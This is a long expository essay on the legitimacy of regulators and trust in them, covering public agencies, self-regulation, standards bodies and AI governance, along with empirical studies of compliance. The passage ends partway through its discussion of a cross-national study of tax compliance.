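# Legitimacy and Trust in Regulation: Agencies, Self-Regulation, Internet Standards Bodies and AI

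## What regulatory authority, legitimacy and trust are

Regulation is a sustained attempt to change how other people behave in order to deal with a shared problem, usually through rules and some means of putting them into effect. This definition, from the legal scholar Julia Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008), doesn't limit who can regulate. Governments do a great deal of it, but so do trade associations, groups of engineers, charities and companies. All of them need regulatory authority, which is the standing to make rules that other people treat as a reason to act, whether or not the rules are backed by force.

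A tax office can audit a return, impose a penalty and go to court for the money. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the technical specifications that computers use to exchange data on the internet, but it cannot penalise anyone. According to *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004), an IETF standard describes how to do something if you want to do it, and implies no attempt to mandate or police its use. Newcomers sometimes expect enforcement, and Mark Nottingham records that the stock reply from IETF participants is, "There are no standards police." Network operators and equipment vendors still often adopt the standards, as the IETF notes in its introduction to itself. Fear of the rule-maker may partly explain why people pay their taxes, but it cannot explain why a manufacturer builds a router to an IETF specification.

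### Four kinds of regulator

The tax office is a public agency, which acts under a legal mandate and can call on the courts. The IETF is a standards body, which publishes technical specifications that others may adopt. Self-regulatory organisations fall between the two. An industry runs or funds them, and they make and enforce rules for its members. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, a central organisation keeps a code of practice and regional bodies adapt it to local conditions. The arrangement is called co-regulation when a public authority supervises this kind of rule-making and can step in.

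Companies also make rules for their users. A social network decides what people may post, an app store decides which programs it will carry, and an AI company decides what customers may do with its models. Those who break the rules can lose access. Similarly, under the Equator Principles, which Black describes, many banks wrote environmental conditions into loans for dams and pipelines, though no single organisation had the job of issuing, interpreting or revising the principles.

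These categories overlap. The European Union wrote the accounting standards of a private body, the International Accounting Standards Board, into its own law, which gave them a legal force the board could not have given them itself. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) argued more generally that private associations either depend on their members' voluntary compliance or exercise power over them "in the shadow of the state", whose laws and enforcement they need when members refuse.

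### Power, authority and two kinds of legitimacy

The sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person can carry out their own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. An armed robber and a customs officer who demands a bribe both have power in this sense, but their victims don't feel that they ought to obey. In an example from the legal philosopher Herbert Hart, which the criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe retell, the victim of a gunman feels *obliged* to hand over the money. Citizens who accept the state's claim to authority, by contrast, feel an *obligation* to obey it, which they might acknowledge even when nobody is watching.

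Legitimacy is the rightfulness of such authority, and the word has two easily confused senses. Normative legitimacy means having the right to make rules, judged by a moral or political standard. Perceived legitimacy means that the people affected believe a body has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the second sense to Weber, for whom a regime was legitimate if its participants had faith in it, whether because it was old, because they believed in the ruler personally, or because they trusted the legality of its rules.

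A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Hereditary rulers governed for centuries over subjects who thought noble birth conferred superior qualities. This belief gave the rulers perceived legitimacy, though by most present-day standards they had no right to rule. Conversely, a drug regulator could have a lawful mandate, honest staff and a good safety record, but a rumour could convince half the public that it takes money from manufacturers. The regulator would still pass most moral tests of the right to rule, even though half the public would deny that it has that right.

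David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, thought Weber's definition of legitimacy as belief had been close to a disaster for social science. It implies that a government that wants more legitimacy needs better publicity, and that the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations failed. Beetham proposed that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, rather than when people believe it is legitimate. His example was the British electoral system, which by 1991 was producing parliaments that matched the votes cast less and less well. Voters' beliefs about representation had not changed, but the results no longer fit them as closely, so on Beetham's account the system was losing legitimacy before people publicly acknowledged it.

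Beetham set three tests for legitimate power. Rulers must have gained and used their power according to established rules, beliefs they share with the ruled must justify those rules, and the ruled must have done something that their society counts as consent, such as voting or swearing an oath. An agency that exceeds its statute fails the first test. One that follows a statute that shared beliefs no longer justify fails the second, and has what Beetham called a legitimacy deficit. Members who leave a voluntary scheme withdraw their consent, which he called delegitimation.

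Beetham considered it redundant to ask people whether they believe a body is legitimate, because all three tests draw on public evidence. That seems too strong for regulators. What firms and users do next depends partly on what they think now, and a body whose rules cross borders has no single society whose shared beliefs an analyst could consult. But his argument is a useful caution about surveys, because a regulator can do well in polls while the gap between its conduct and its public's expectations widens.

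### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on a body's competence, honesty and intentions without checking each act. It overlaps with perceived legitimacy, but a person can have one without the other. A taxpayer may accept that the tax office has the right to collect and still check its arithmetic. A shopper may trust a consumer magazine's safety tests without thinking the magazine has the right to ban a product. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) counts people's trust that officials act with integrity and without bias among the supports of legitimate procedure, as a "soft" requirement beside the "hard" one of legality.

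A regulatory body is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. The political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), linked trust and trustworthiness through interests. In his account, people trust someone when they think that person has his or her own reasons to take their interests seriously, for instance because both sides want the relationship to last. Hardin concluded that most citizens know far too little about the officials who govern them to trust a government in this sense, and can only expect it to keep behaving roughly as it has.

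More trust is therefore not always better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that we should want well-placed trust, given only to the trustworthy. Suppose now that the rumour about the drug regulator is true and manufacturers do steer its decisions, a condition known as regulatory capture. People who trust the regulator will take medicines they ought to have questioned, and a campaign that restored public confidence without changing the regulator would make them worse off. Patients who distrust a careful regulator, on the other hand, may refuse a drug that would have helped them.

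### On what grounds people accept a regulator

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguishes three grounds on which people accept an organisation. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on people's self-interest, moral legitimacy on their approval, and cognitive legitimacy on their finding the organisation comprehensible or taking it for granted. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-governmental body that certifies timber from well-managed forests, has had both pragmatic and moral legitimacy. Black explains that suppliers accept its rules because certified wood sells, and consumers prefer certified wood because they think the council's aims are right. A government's authority to issue driving licences has cognitive legitimacy, because few drivers ever question it.

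Black, drawing on Suchman and others, ranks pragmatic acceptance as the least resilient of these grounds and cognitive acceptance as the most. A supplier that follows the FSC for the sake of sales, for example, has no reason to continue when the sales stop. A regulator can strengthen the first two grounds by serving its members' interests or by consulting more widely than the law requires, but it has much less control over what people take for granted.

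A second classification concerns the regulator's side of the relationship. Scharpf based it on Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part, and decisions bind because they express the preferences of those who must live with them. Output legitimacy comes from results, and decisions bind because they solve problems that people could not solve alone or through the market. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which she described as governing *with* the people. It depends on the process between input and output, in particular on whether officials answer for their decisions, whether outsiders can see how they are made and whether organised groups have access to the process.

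The European Union has examples of all three kinds of legitimacy. The European Parliament has input legitimacy because citizens elect it. The European Central Bank is unelected, so its claim to legitimacy depends on output, meaning how well its policies perform. The European Commission seeks throughput legitimacy when it consults outside groups while drafting a law.

Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Scharpf observed that government by consensus has strong input legitimacy, but the search for agreement may block any effective solution when interests conflict. Many scholars assume that each can also compensate for the other, so that good results make up for limited participation, or a popular mandate makes up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that procedure is different, because even impeccable procedure cannot compensate for bad outcomes or for shutting citizens out, while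 defective procedure can cast doubt on a decision that was otherwise popular and effective.

### Audiences that want different things

Regulators rarely have a single public, as "those affected" has implied so far. On Black's definition, a legitimate regulator needs acceptance both from those it seeks to govern and from those on whose behalf it claims to govern. These are usually different people, such as a factory owner and the residents downwind. Non-state regulators also need acceptance from the governments, campaign groups and other regulators whose help they rely on. Black calls each of these groups a legitimacy community, and their demands may be incompatible.

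Who sits on the governing board is a common cause of conflict. Regulated firms want people from their own industry, or at least technical experts. Campaigners and governments want a wider range of members and may see a board full of experts as evidence of capture. The FSC tried to manage this conflict by dividing its members into social, environmental and economic chambers and balancing the votes between them.

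Standard-setting bodies that get outside help have to make concessions in return. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Both objected to its blacklists of non-complying countries, and it had to drop the blacklists to get their support. The accounting standards board gained greatly when the EU adopted its standards. The EU and the United States then demanded a new body to monitor the trustees who oversee the board, because they did not consider expertise in accountancy enough.

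ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, is Black's example of a regulator that tried to satisfy everyone. It repeatedly changed its membership, structure and procedures in response to competing demands. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell, whom Black cites, judged that it ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes. ICANN had modelled procedures on those of the IETF, which internet engineers widely accepted, but that acceptance largely failed to carry over to ICANN.

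A regulator cannot always reassure one audience with a remedy designed for another. A financial audit may satisfy people who worry about waste, but it does not address the complaint that nobody elected the decision-makers.

Black therefore expects regulators to choose which demands to meet. They are more likely to resist a demand when they depend little on the group making it, when it fits badly with their own aims or would tie their hands, when the group cannot coerce them, when few others share the demand, and when the consequences of giving way are uncertain. Black's example in 2008 was the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which was then refusing to admit China and India. The committee admitted both in 2009, after the financial crisis. This fits Black's account if the crisis had made the committee more dependent on the two countries, but a single case is weak evidence, and Black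 offered the account as a hypothesis in a field with very little research.

### Two claims in the word "precondition"

People often call legitimacy a precondition of regulation, which can mean two things. The first is that a regulator without normative legitimacy has no right to rule. This is true by definition, so compliance data can't support or refute it. The disagreement is over which standard gives a regulator that right.

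The second claim is that people will not obey a regulator they do not see as legitimate. This claim is causal, so evidence can bear on it. Scharpf (2009) gives the mechanism in *Legitimacy in the Multilevel European Polity*: shared beliefs in legitimacy make people feel obliged to follow even unwelcome rules, which reduces the need for controls and sanctions and their cost. A government needs such beliefs to be both effective and liberal. Scharpf adds that this need rises with the sacrifice a rule demands and falls where people can opt out.

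Taken literally, the causal claim is too strong. Beetham points out that incentives and sanctions can sustain power without legitimacy. But coercion then has to be far more extensive, which is expensive, and those in power have only force to protect them. The communist governments of Eastern Europe lasted for as long as people expected Soviet troops to back them, and fell quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that the troops would not come. Even when such power survives, the quality of cooperation suffers. Beetham gives the example of a teacher who spends the lesson keeping order because the pupils see no value in education.

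A tax office that has lost public acceptance can therefore carry on for some time with more inspectors and heavier penalties. The IETF has no inspectors, but its standards could still remain in use after people stop believing it has the right to set them, because a manufacturer may follow a specification simply to make its equipment work with everyone else's. This self-interested acceptance lasts only while the other manufacturers follow the same specification.

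## When a regulator is entitled to be obeyed

A builder has reason to keep gas pipes away from electric cables whether or not a rule requires it. A legitimate regulator adds a reason to follow the rule because of who made it, whatever the builder thinks of the rule itself. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) compares it to belonging to a club, where members who have agreed to the rules have a reason to follow even those they think are useless.

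Philosophers also disagree about how much legitimacy requires. According to Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that people have an obligation to obey a legitimate authority. Buchanan and Keohane require only that rule-makers be morally justified in making rules and penalizing people who break them, and that other people have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere. A regulator could meet this weaker standard even if people had no obligation to obey it.

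### Consent

According to the argument from consent, people can bind themselves by agreeing to follow someone else's rules. The agreement binds them only if they made it voluntarily and knew roughly what it covered. If firms have agreed in this way to follow a regulator's rules, they are obliged to obey the regulator within the terms they accepted, even when they dislike a particular rule.

This fits a trade association whose members sign a code of practice. It fits a standards body less well, because a manufacturer that builds to a published specification has not signed anything. The manufacturer has not promised to use the next version or to let the publisher judge its products. Like a firm that follows an IETF standard, it need not accept the publisher's authority.

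Even a signature may not count as consent if refusing would have shut the firm out of its market. Buchanan and Keohane make this point about the World Trade Organization (WTO). A weak democratic state joins because staying out would be very costly, so its membership is hardly voluntary, and most theorists think consent must be substantially voluntary to confer legitimacy. They cite the political scientist Richard Steinberg's work on the trade talks of 1986–94, in which poor countries had such unattractive alternatives that their consent to the new rules was nominal. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) considers whether users' consent to terms and conditions could give an online company authority over them. That is hard to believe if they cannot do without the company's service.

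A defender of consent can reply that a bad alternative does not by itself void an agreement. A patient who will die without an operation still consents to it, and the surgeon may rely on that consent. Whether consent counts seems to depend on who made refusal harmful. If a firm uses a certain plug because it fits the sockets that other people have already chosen, nobody has threatened the firm. But if the companies that wrote the plug standard refuse to trade with anyone outside their association, they have created the pressure to agree and can't cite the agreement as proof of their right to rule. The WTO is a harder case, because its members did not create poor countries' need for trade but do control the terms of entry.

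A firm that adopts a standard to avoid being cut off can therefore be acting voluntarily, provided that the standard's owners did not arrange the cutoff. Even then, the firm has accepted only the version it adopted.

Consent also binds only those who give it. When a factory's owner joins a safety scheme, the nearby residents sign nothing, so the scheme's managers cannot claim that the residents agreed to its pollution limits. Governments often consent on their citizens' behalf, but Buchanan and Keohane point out that a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on to a regulator.

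### Democratic authorisation

Democratic theorists argue that the people a decision affects have equal standing and should therefore have an equal say in it, whether or not they signed an agreement. They may exercise that say through representatives, who may in turn delegate. On this view, a body that decides for others without such authorisation has no right to do so. Erman and Furendal's *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* illustrates direct and indirect authorisation with the European Union, whose Parliament is elected and whose Commission is appointed by elected national governments.

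A public agency usually has a place in such a chain, because a legislature created it. Private and transnational bodies have no electorate, and it is hard to say who would belong to one. The voters for an accounting standards board might be accountants, investors or everyone with a pension. Buchanan and Keohane add that the world has no political structure through which people could exercise control at the global level, and no worldwide public in the habit of discussing common problems. A federation of existing states would not solve this, because many of those states are undemocratic.

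Equal votes would raise another difficulty. A landlocked country and a nation of shipowners have very different stakes in a rule on ballast water. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that under the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, international law made by equal votes would be illegitimate where stakes are unequal.

One solution is for elected governments to delegate authority to a private body through a mandate, so that it needs no electorate of its own. Erman and Furendal cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate from the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states carry out humanitarian law.

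But each further delegation weakens voters' control. Buchanan and Keohane think that at some point voters have so little influence over how officials use their power that their authorisation is only nominal. A legislature could try to prevent this by setting the goals itself and delegating only the technical means, but the two are hard to separate. The conference paper *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* describes technical standards as translating abstract values into measurable criteria. If a law requires machines to be "acceptably safe", the engineers who set the threshold also decide how many injuries are acceptable.

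### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that an authority's legitimacy depends mainly on whether obeying it helps people do better at what they already had reason to do.

The theory centres on the normal justification thesis. According to the thesis, the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to B independently of A's directives by accepting those directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow the reasons directly. Hershovitz suggests correcting "comply" to "conform", because in Raz's vocabulary people comply with a reason only when they act *for* that reason, and someone who follows an order acts on the order instead.

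Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. The independence condition limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. The dependence condition requires the authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A legitimate directive replaces some of those people's own reasons, whereas a request only adds to them.

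Suppose a public agency sets the maximum pressure for industrial boilers, and its engineers have studied hundreds of explosions. The owner of a small laundry has good reason to keep her staff safe, but she knows nothing about metal fatigue, so she would have to guess at a safe setting. She will do better by following the agency's limit than by guessing, so the agency has authority over her on boiler pressure. She should not weigh the limit against her hunch that the boiler could take a little more, because the agency has already considered the boiler's strength and she would be counting it twice.

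The same agency may have no authority over a boiler manufacturer whose metallurgists know more than the agency's. But Hershovitz describes a sick doctor who knows slightly more about his illness than a colleague does, yet would do better to follow the colleague, because his emotional involvement biases him. A manufacturer that profits from high-pressure boilers has similar reason to doubt its own judgement. The manufacturer also can't escape the agency's authority by not caring about workers. Raz thought that reasons derive from what is valuable and apply to people whatever they believe.

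The agency has to meet the other conditions too. If it lowered the limit to keep out foreign boilers, it would be acting on a reason unrelated to the laundry owner's own reasons, and it would fail the dependence condition. Raz also wrote that "to exist authorities must be knowable". If the agency kept its accident record secret, the owner could not form a reliable belief that its limits were better than her guesses.

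Some regulators can pass Raz's test without superior expertise. When agreeing on an answer matters more than finding the best one, as with which side of the road to drive on, a body that can settle the question helps everyone. This is a promising basis for a standards body's authority over plugs or data formats.

Critics reply that being useful is different from being entitled to command. Himma (2007) makes this objection in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*. Hershovitz argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If a self-appointed panel of engineers had a slightly better record than an agency created by an elected parliament, the thesis would seem to favour the panel.

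Raz can partly answer this objection, because people who follow an expert still use their own judgement to choose whom to follow, as they do when they take advice or rely on an instrument. His independence condition also rules out authority over decisions that people should make for themselves, even if they make them badly. But on this account authority varies from person to person and subject to subject, and Coke (2018) raises the worry that people may be justified in obeying selectively. Raz accepts much of this, since he denies any general obligation to obey the law. Selective obedience seems tolerable in a theory of expert advice, but a regulator normally claims the right to bind a whole industry and to penalise firms that disobey.

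It is also unresolved whether people must believe that an authority meets Raz's conditions for it to have authority over them. Kirby finds support for both answers in Raz's work. If belief is necessary, authority is compatible with self-reliance, but a government has no authority over citizens who wrongly doubt that it meets the conditions.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the WTO and the UN Security Council, whose members need them to work but disagree about what justice requires. If every government supported only institutions that it considered fully just, few would get enough support to function. They therefore propose a standard that is less demanding than justice but more demanding than mutual advantage. It includes a strong presumption that an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and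 three criteria for the institution's conduct.

An institution has *minimal moral acceptability* if it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It offers *comparative benefit* if it provides goods that people could not otherwise obtain. Its claim to comparative benefit is weaker if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be excessively burdensome. It has *institutional integrity* if its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals. The United Nations failed badly on integrity in its Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN oversight bodies did not follow prescribed accountability procedures.

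An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the criteria and meets them more fully. An institution that lacks integrity might still be legitimate if it protects basic rights and every alternative is worse.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, since insiders hold most of the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore make openness part of the standard. If an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, there is a presumption that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer has reason to expect a bad car when the seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. Independent groups must also be able to check the information and put it into usable form.

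Openness must include letting people question whom the institution answers to. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. Making it more accountable to those donors would not help the people affected by its loans, who need a way to challenge the arrangement.

Buchanan and Keohane do not require global institutions to be fully democratic, because the conditions for democracy are missing at the global level and insisting on it would mean losing valuable institutions. They also doubt that the consent of elected governments is enough. Such governments tend to neglect foreigners, so an institution could have every democracy's consent and still ignore many of the people it affects. Open argument in which anyone can take part serves some democratic values, including equal regard for everyone's basic interests, without a world electorate.

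Erman and Furendal, writing about AI, give more weight to authorisation. They criticise judging AI governance by its results, because this takes the agenda as given and ignores who set it. For AI governance to be democratic, the people AI affects must decide its goals together. Technology companies' knowledge and market power give them influence, but nobody has authorised them to decide for others, and in regulatory discussions they represent only themselves. A company that publishes its safety tests and listens to critics may become what Erman and Furendal call an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as transparency, but that does not make it a "democratic agent", which decides on other people's behalf with their authorisation.

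*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) concludes that robust legal frameworks are essential. On perceived legitimacy, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly concludes that good corporate procedure cannot by itself supply the public authorisation people look for.

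These positions are closer than they first appear. Erman and Furendal accept that the democratic ideal seems unattainable globally. Buchanan and Keohane allow people to challenge an institution's goals but not to vote on them, and they never say that openness makes it democratic. The two sides disagree over whether a body may rule without democratic authorisation when none is available. Buchanan and Keohane seem to have the better case where a problem crosses borders and no elected body can handle it, because refusing to recognise any authority would leave people unprotected. But their argument rests on necessity, and the absence of a world parliament does not excuse a private regulator inside a single democracy from needing a mandate.

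### A safety body founded by three firms

Imagine a democratic country where the three largest makers of home batteries sell 80 per cent of them. After a series of house fires, the three firms set up a safety board, appoint its directors and pay its whole budget. The board's engineers are excellent, and fires in the batteries it certifies fall by half. The board publishes its rules but keeps its test results secret. Insurers soon refuse to cover homes with uncertified batteries, so a small fourth manufacturer signs the board's code. The code requires a $2 million fire test for each model, which the large firms can afford much more easily.

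Consent gives the board a strong claim over its three founders, who chose the arrangement freely. Its claim over the small manufacturer depends on why the insurers excluded uncertified batteries. The manufacturer's signature may bind it if the insurers decided on their own after looking at the fire statistics, but probably does not if the founders pressed them to do it. People who live next door to a house with a battery have not consented at all.

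Under the democratic test, the three firms may make rules for themselves, but they have no right to decide for the public how much fire risk is acceptable. The board's good results don't give it that right, but a law delegating the decision to the board would, especially if parliament set the permitted risk and could overrule the board.

Raz's test applies to each rule separately. The board may well have authority over the small manufacturer on how far apart to place battery cells, even if the firm never signed the code, because the board's engineers know more. It has no authority over the firm on the expensive fire test if the founders wanted that rule to burden a rival. The secrecy makes it hard for the small firm to know which kind of rule it faces. The founders have their own experts and may gain little from the board's advice, unless the board is better at resisting pressure to launch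 a product early. Consent is therefore the strongest ground for the board's authority over the founders, while Raz's test may be the strongest ground for its authority over the small firm.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for institutions made up of states, though Keohane later adapted it to places without strong government or democratic publics. The board's record against this standard is mixed. Fewer fires are a benefit, but a public agency might achieve the same reduction without burdening small firms, and the secret test results count heavily against the board. On its first day, the board could not have shown any benefit. *‘Says who?’* (Black 2017) describes a similar "legitimacy paradox" among transnational regulators, whose legitimacy depends partly on their effectiveness.

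Publishing the test results would help the board meet Raz's test and Buchanan and Keohane's, but it would not make the small firm's signature more voluntary or give the public a vote. The table sets out what such a private regulator can and cannot claim.

| Ground | What it can claim | What it cannot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Members who joined freely must keep to the code they accepted | Authority over outsiders, or over firms that its own members forced to join |
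| Democratic authorisation | Authority within a mandate from an elected body | A right to decide for the public because it is expert, open or well-intentioned |
| Raz's service conception | Authority over those who do better by following its rules than by relying on their own judgement | General authority over an industry, or authority for rules that serve only its founders |
| Buchanan and Keohane's standard | Support and non-interference while it brings benefits that outsiders can check | Support on the strength of results it keeps secret, or an exemption from democratic control that is available |

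## How trust and legitimacy affect compliance

The simplest theory of why firms obey rules leaves legitimacy out. In the deterrence model, which economists developed to explain crime and tax evasion, a firm compares the cost of complying with the penalty it risks. Let C be the cost of complying, p the chance that the regulator detects and punishes a breach, and F the penalty. The firm complies if

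C ≤ p × F

Suppose a filter costs a factory $100,000, the fine for not installing one is $1 million, and inspectors catch one in twenty violators. The expected penalty is $50,000, so the factory saves money by breaking the rule.

Now suppose the managers feel that they ought to obey the environmental agency, and let L be the amount they would give up rather than disobey it. The condition becomes

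C ≤ p × F + L

If L is 60, the right-hand side is 110 and the factory buys the filter. The agency could get the same result from managers who feel no obligation by doubling the chance of detection, but it would have to pay for the extra inspections.

Penalties may also change L. The psychologist Tom Tyler and Avital Mentovich argue in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023) that regulating through threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules and authorities. If that happens, a larger fine can reduce compliance, as in the last row of the table.

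| Situation (C = 100) | p × F | L | Total | Does the factory comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 0 | 50 | No |
| Fine and felt obligation | 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 | 60 | 110 | Yes |
| Double the chance of detection, no obligation | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Larger fine that managers resent | 0.05 × 1,500 = 75 | 20 | 95 | No |

Resentment can also do harm that does not appear in compliance figures. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) quotes the director of an American nursing-home trade association as saying that an owner who thinks a fine is unfair will take the money out of the residents' food and medical supplies.

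People's sense of obligation to comply matters most when their chance of being caught is close to zero. In a monograph published by the Center for Public Health Law Research, Tyler and Mentovich give the example of everyday mask-wearing in a pandemic. No government can watch everyone, so it has to rely on people's willingness to comply.

### What firms tell a regulator they trust

Trust can also affect compliance by changing what the regulator knows. In New South Wales, inspectors visit most sizeable mines about every six weeks. Between visits, only the people at the mine know whether a roof support slipped or a gas alarm failed. If the managers report the problem, the inspectors can deal with a hazard they would probably never have found. But the report is also evidence of a possible offence, so managers will hesitate to make it unless they have some confidence that the inspectors won't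 misuse it.

In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied what happened when the state's mines inspectorate lost that confidence. In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. Over the previous seven years, 33 people had died in the state's coal mines without a prosecution. After an inquiry into Gretley, the government set up an investigations unit staffed mainly by former police officers. By August 2008 the authorities had won 33 prosecutions under an enforcement policy introduced in 1999. Managers particularly resented that a court could convict them for negligence even if they had not been reckless or meant harm.

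Gunningham and Sinclair draw on 151 interviews at 13 mine sites, and on others with company executives, inspectors and union officials. Inspectors told them that managers had once answered questions and handed over documents freely but had since become guarded. One inspector estimated that managers refused to talk without a lawyer 10 to 20 per cent of the time. A mining company complained that the lessons of fatal accidents took more than two years to reach other mines, because everyone involved in a prosecution kept quiet until it ended. Inspectors became cautious too, and many stopped giving safety advice in case a company later used it as a defence.

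Managers had an obvious interest in describing prosecution as harmful, but most of the inspectors interviewed agreed with them that the breakdown in trust was making it harder to improve safety. No one knows whether the mines became more dangerous, because deaths were too few to compare from year to year and the injury records were poor. The study is therefore good evidence that the inspectorate lost information, but much weaker evidence that miners were hurt as a result.

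Regulators need enforcement as well as trust. In an earlier period, the same inspectorate routinely warned managers of an asbestos mine at Baryulgil before inspections, giving them time to clean up and hide the worst breaches. Relations were friendly, but many people died of asbestos-related disease. Gunningham and Sinclair preferred the practice of a minority of inspectors who gave advice first and penalised mines only when they ignored it. Several mines that dealt with such inspectors still reported high levels of trust.

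In *Why openness with health inspectors pays*, Rickwood and Braithwaite studied 410 Australian nursing homes and found that good homes tended to be open with inspectors, while poor ones were not. This could simply mean that good homes have less to hide, but Rickwood and Braithwaite also concluded that the information homes shared helped inspections improve care.

### Whether fair treatment makes people obey

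Tyler argues that regulators can create a sense of obligation through procedural justice, which means treating people with respect, making decisions neutrally and letting people explain themselves. In Trinkner and colleagues' account of the theory, officials' behaviour affects whether people think they were treated fairly, which affects how legitimate they think the authority is, and that affects whether they comply.

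The best-known evidence comes from Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Chicago residents. Tyler interviewed 1,575 randomly chosen residents by telephone in the spring of 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. He asked about their views of the police and courts, their recent dealings with them and how far they obeyed the law. People's decisions about whether to comply depended mainly on whether they believed that breaking the law was morally wrong and that the authorities were legitimate. Perceived legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures, which included giving people a chance to have their say.

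Tyler interviewed the same people twice, so he could check whether changes in a person's attitudes went with changes in their behaviour. But he relied on people to report their own lawbreaking, and only 291 of those in the second round had had a substantial encounter with the police or courts. Hamilton (1991), in a largely admiring review titled *Understanding Legal Compliance*, pointed out that several causal models can often fit such data equally well, and that the two-round results most needed replication. She also suspected that the theory might hold only in stable and fairly prosperous democracies, since people without enough food may not be satisfied with the freedom to complain about it.

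Makkai and Braithwaite applied the theory to organisations rather than individuals, and used inspection results instead of people's own accounts. In 1987 the Australian government began taking over the inspection of nursing homes from the states. Its inspectors rated each home against 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. When a second inspector independently rated 50 of the homes, the two sets of scores agreed very closely. Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341, mostly 18 to 20 months later. After the second visit, the researchers asked the directors of nursing whether the inspectors had been consistent and unbiased, had respected their rights and listened to them, and would correct mistakes.

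Overall fairness did not predict whether a home improved. In an analysis of 192 homes, each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale was associated with only 0.15 more standards met, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true effect could easily have been zero. The directors' expectations of being caught and punished didn't predict improvement either. But homes improved more if their inspectors reported praising often. A difference of one standard deviation in praise was associated with about one and a half more standards met.

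One component of fairness, the directors' sense of having some control over the process, did predict improvement. Makkai and Braithwaite had expected control to matter most. The timing of the questions makes the result hard to interpret, because a director whose home had just received better ratings might well have felt that the inspectors had listened. Makkai and Braithwaite called for experiments to settle whether a sense of control leads to improvement or improvement leads to a sense of control.

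Directors who thought the process was fair were much more satisfied with the inspection programme (a correlation of 0.54), but the ratings their homes received had little to do with their satisfaction. A regulator could therefore become more popular with the firms it inspects without changing how those firms behave. However, the industry was fairly contented, and directors agreed with inspectors on an average of 28.5 of the 31 ratings. Fairness might matter more where relations are hostile.

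Other studies of the same homes found more evidence that trust and detection affect compliance. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that homes improved after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Inspectors also had less trust in homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so their trust may partly have reflected how well a home was already run. An earlier test of the deterrence model, *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some evidence that homes complied better when their directors expected inspectors to detect breaches. It found no evidence that the likelihood or severity of punishment made a difference.

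### Trust and power in tax collection

Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, call tax compliance quasi-voluntary. Most people choose to pay without a visit from an inspector, but they know that the state can punish those who don't.

The "slippery slope" framework, developed by the psychologist Erich Kirchler and his colleagues, explains tax compliance by two perceptions. *Trust* is the belief that the tax authorities mean well and work for the common good, and *power* is the belief that they can catch and punish evaders. According to the framework, a high level of either is enough to make most people pay. Trust produces voluntary compliance. Power produces enforced compliance, which costs more because the authorities have to keep auditing honest taxpayers as well as evaders.

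Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations*, tested the framework on 14,509 students. Each student read about an imaginary country, Varosia, with the same size and population as their own. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of four descriptions of its tax authorities, which were either trusted or distrusted and either powerful or weak. The students then answered questions about how they would behave as taxpayers there.

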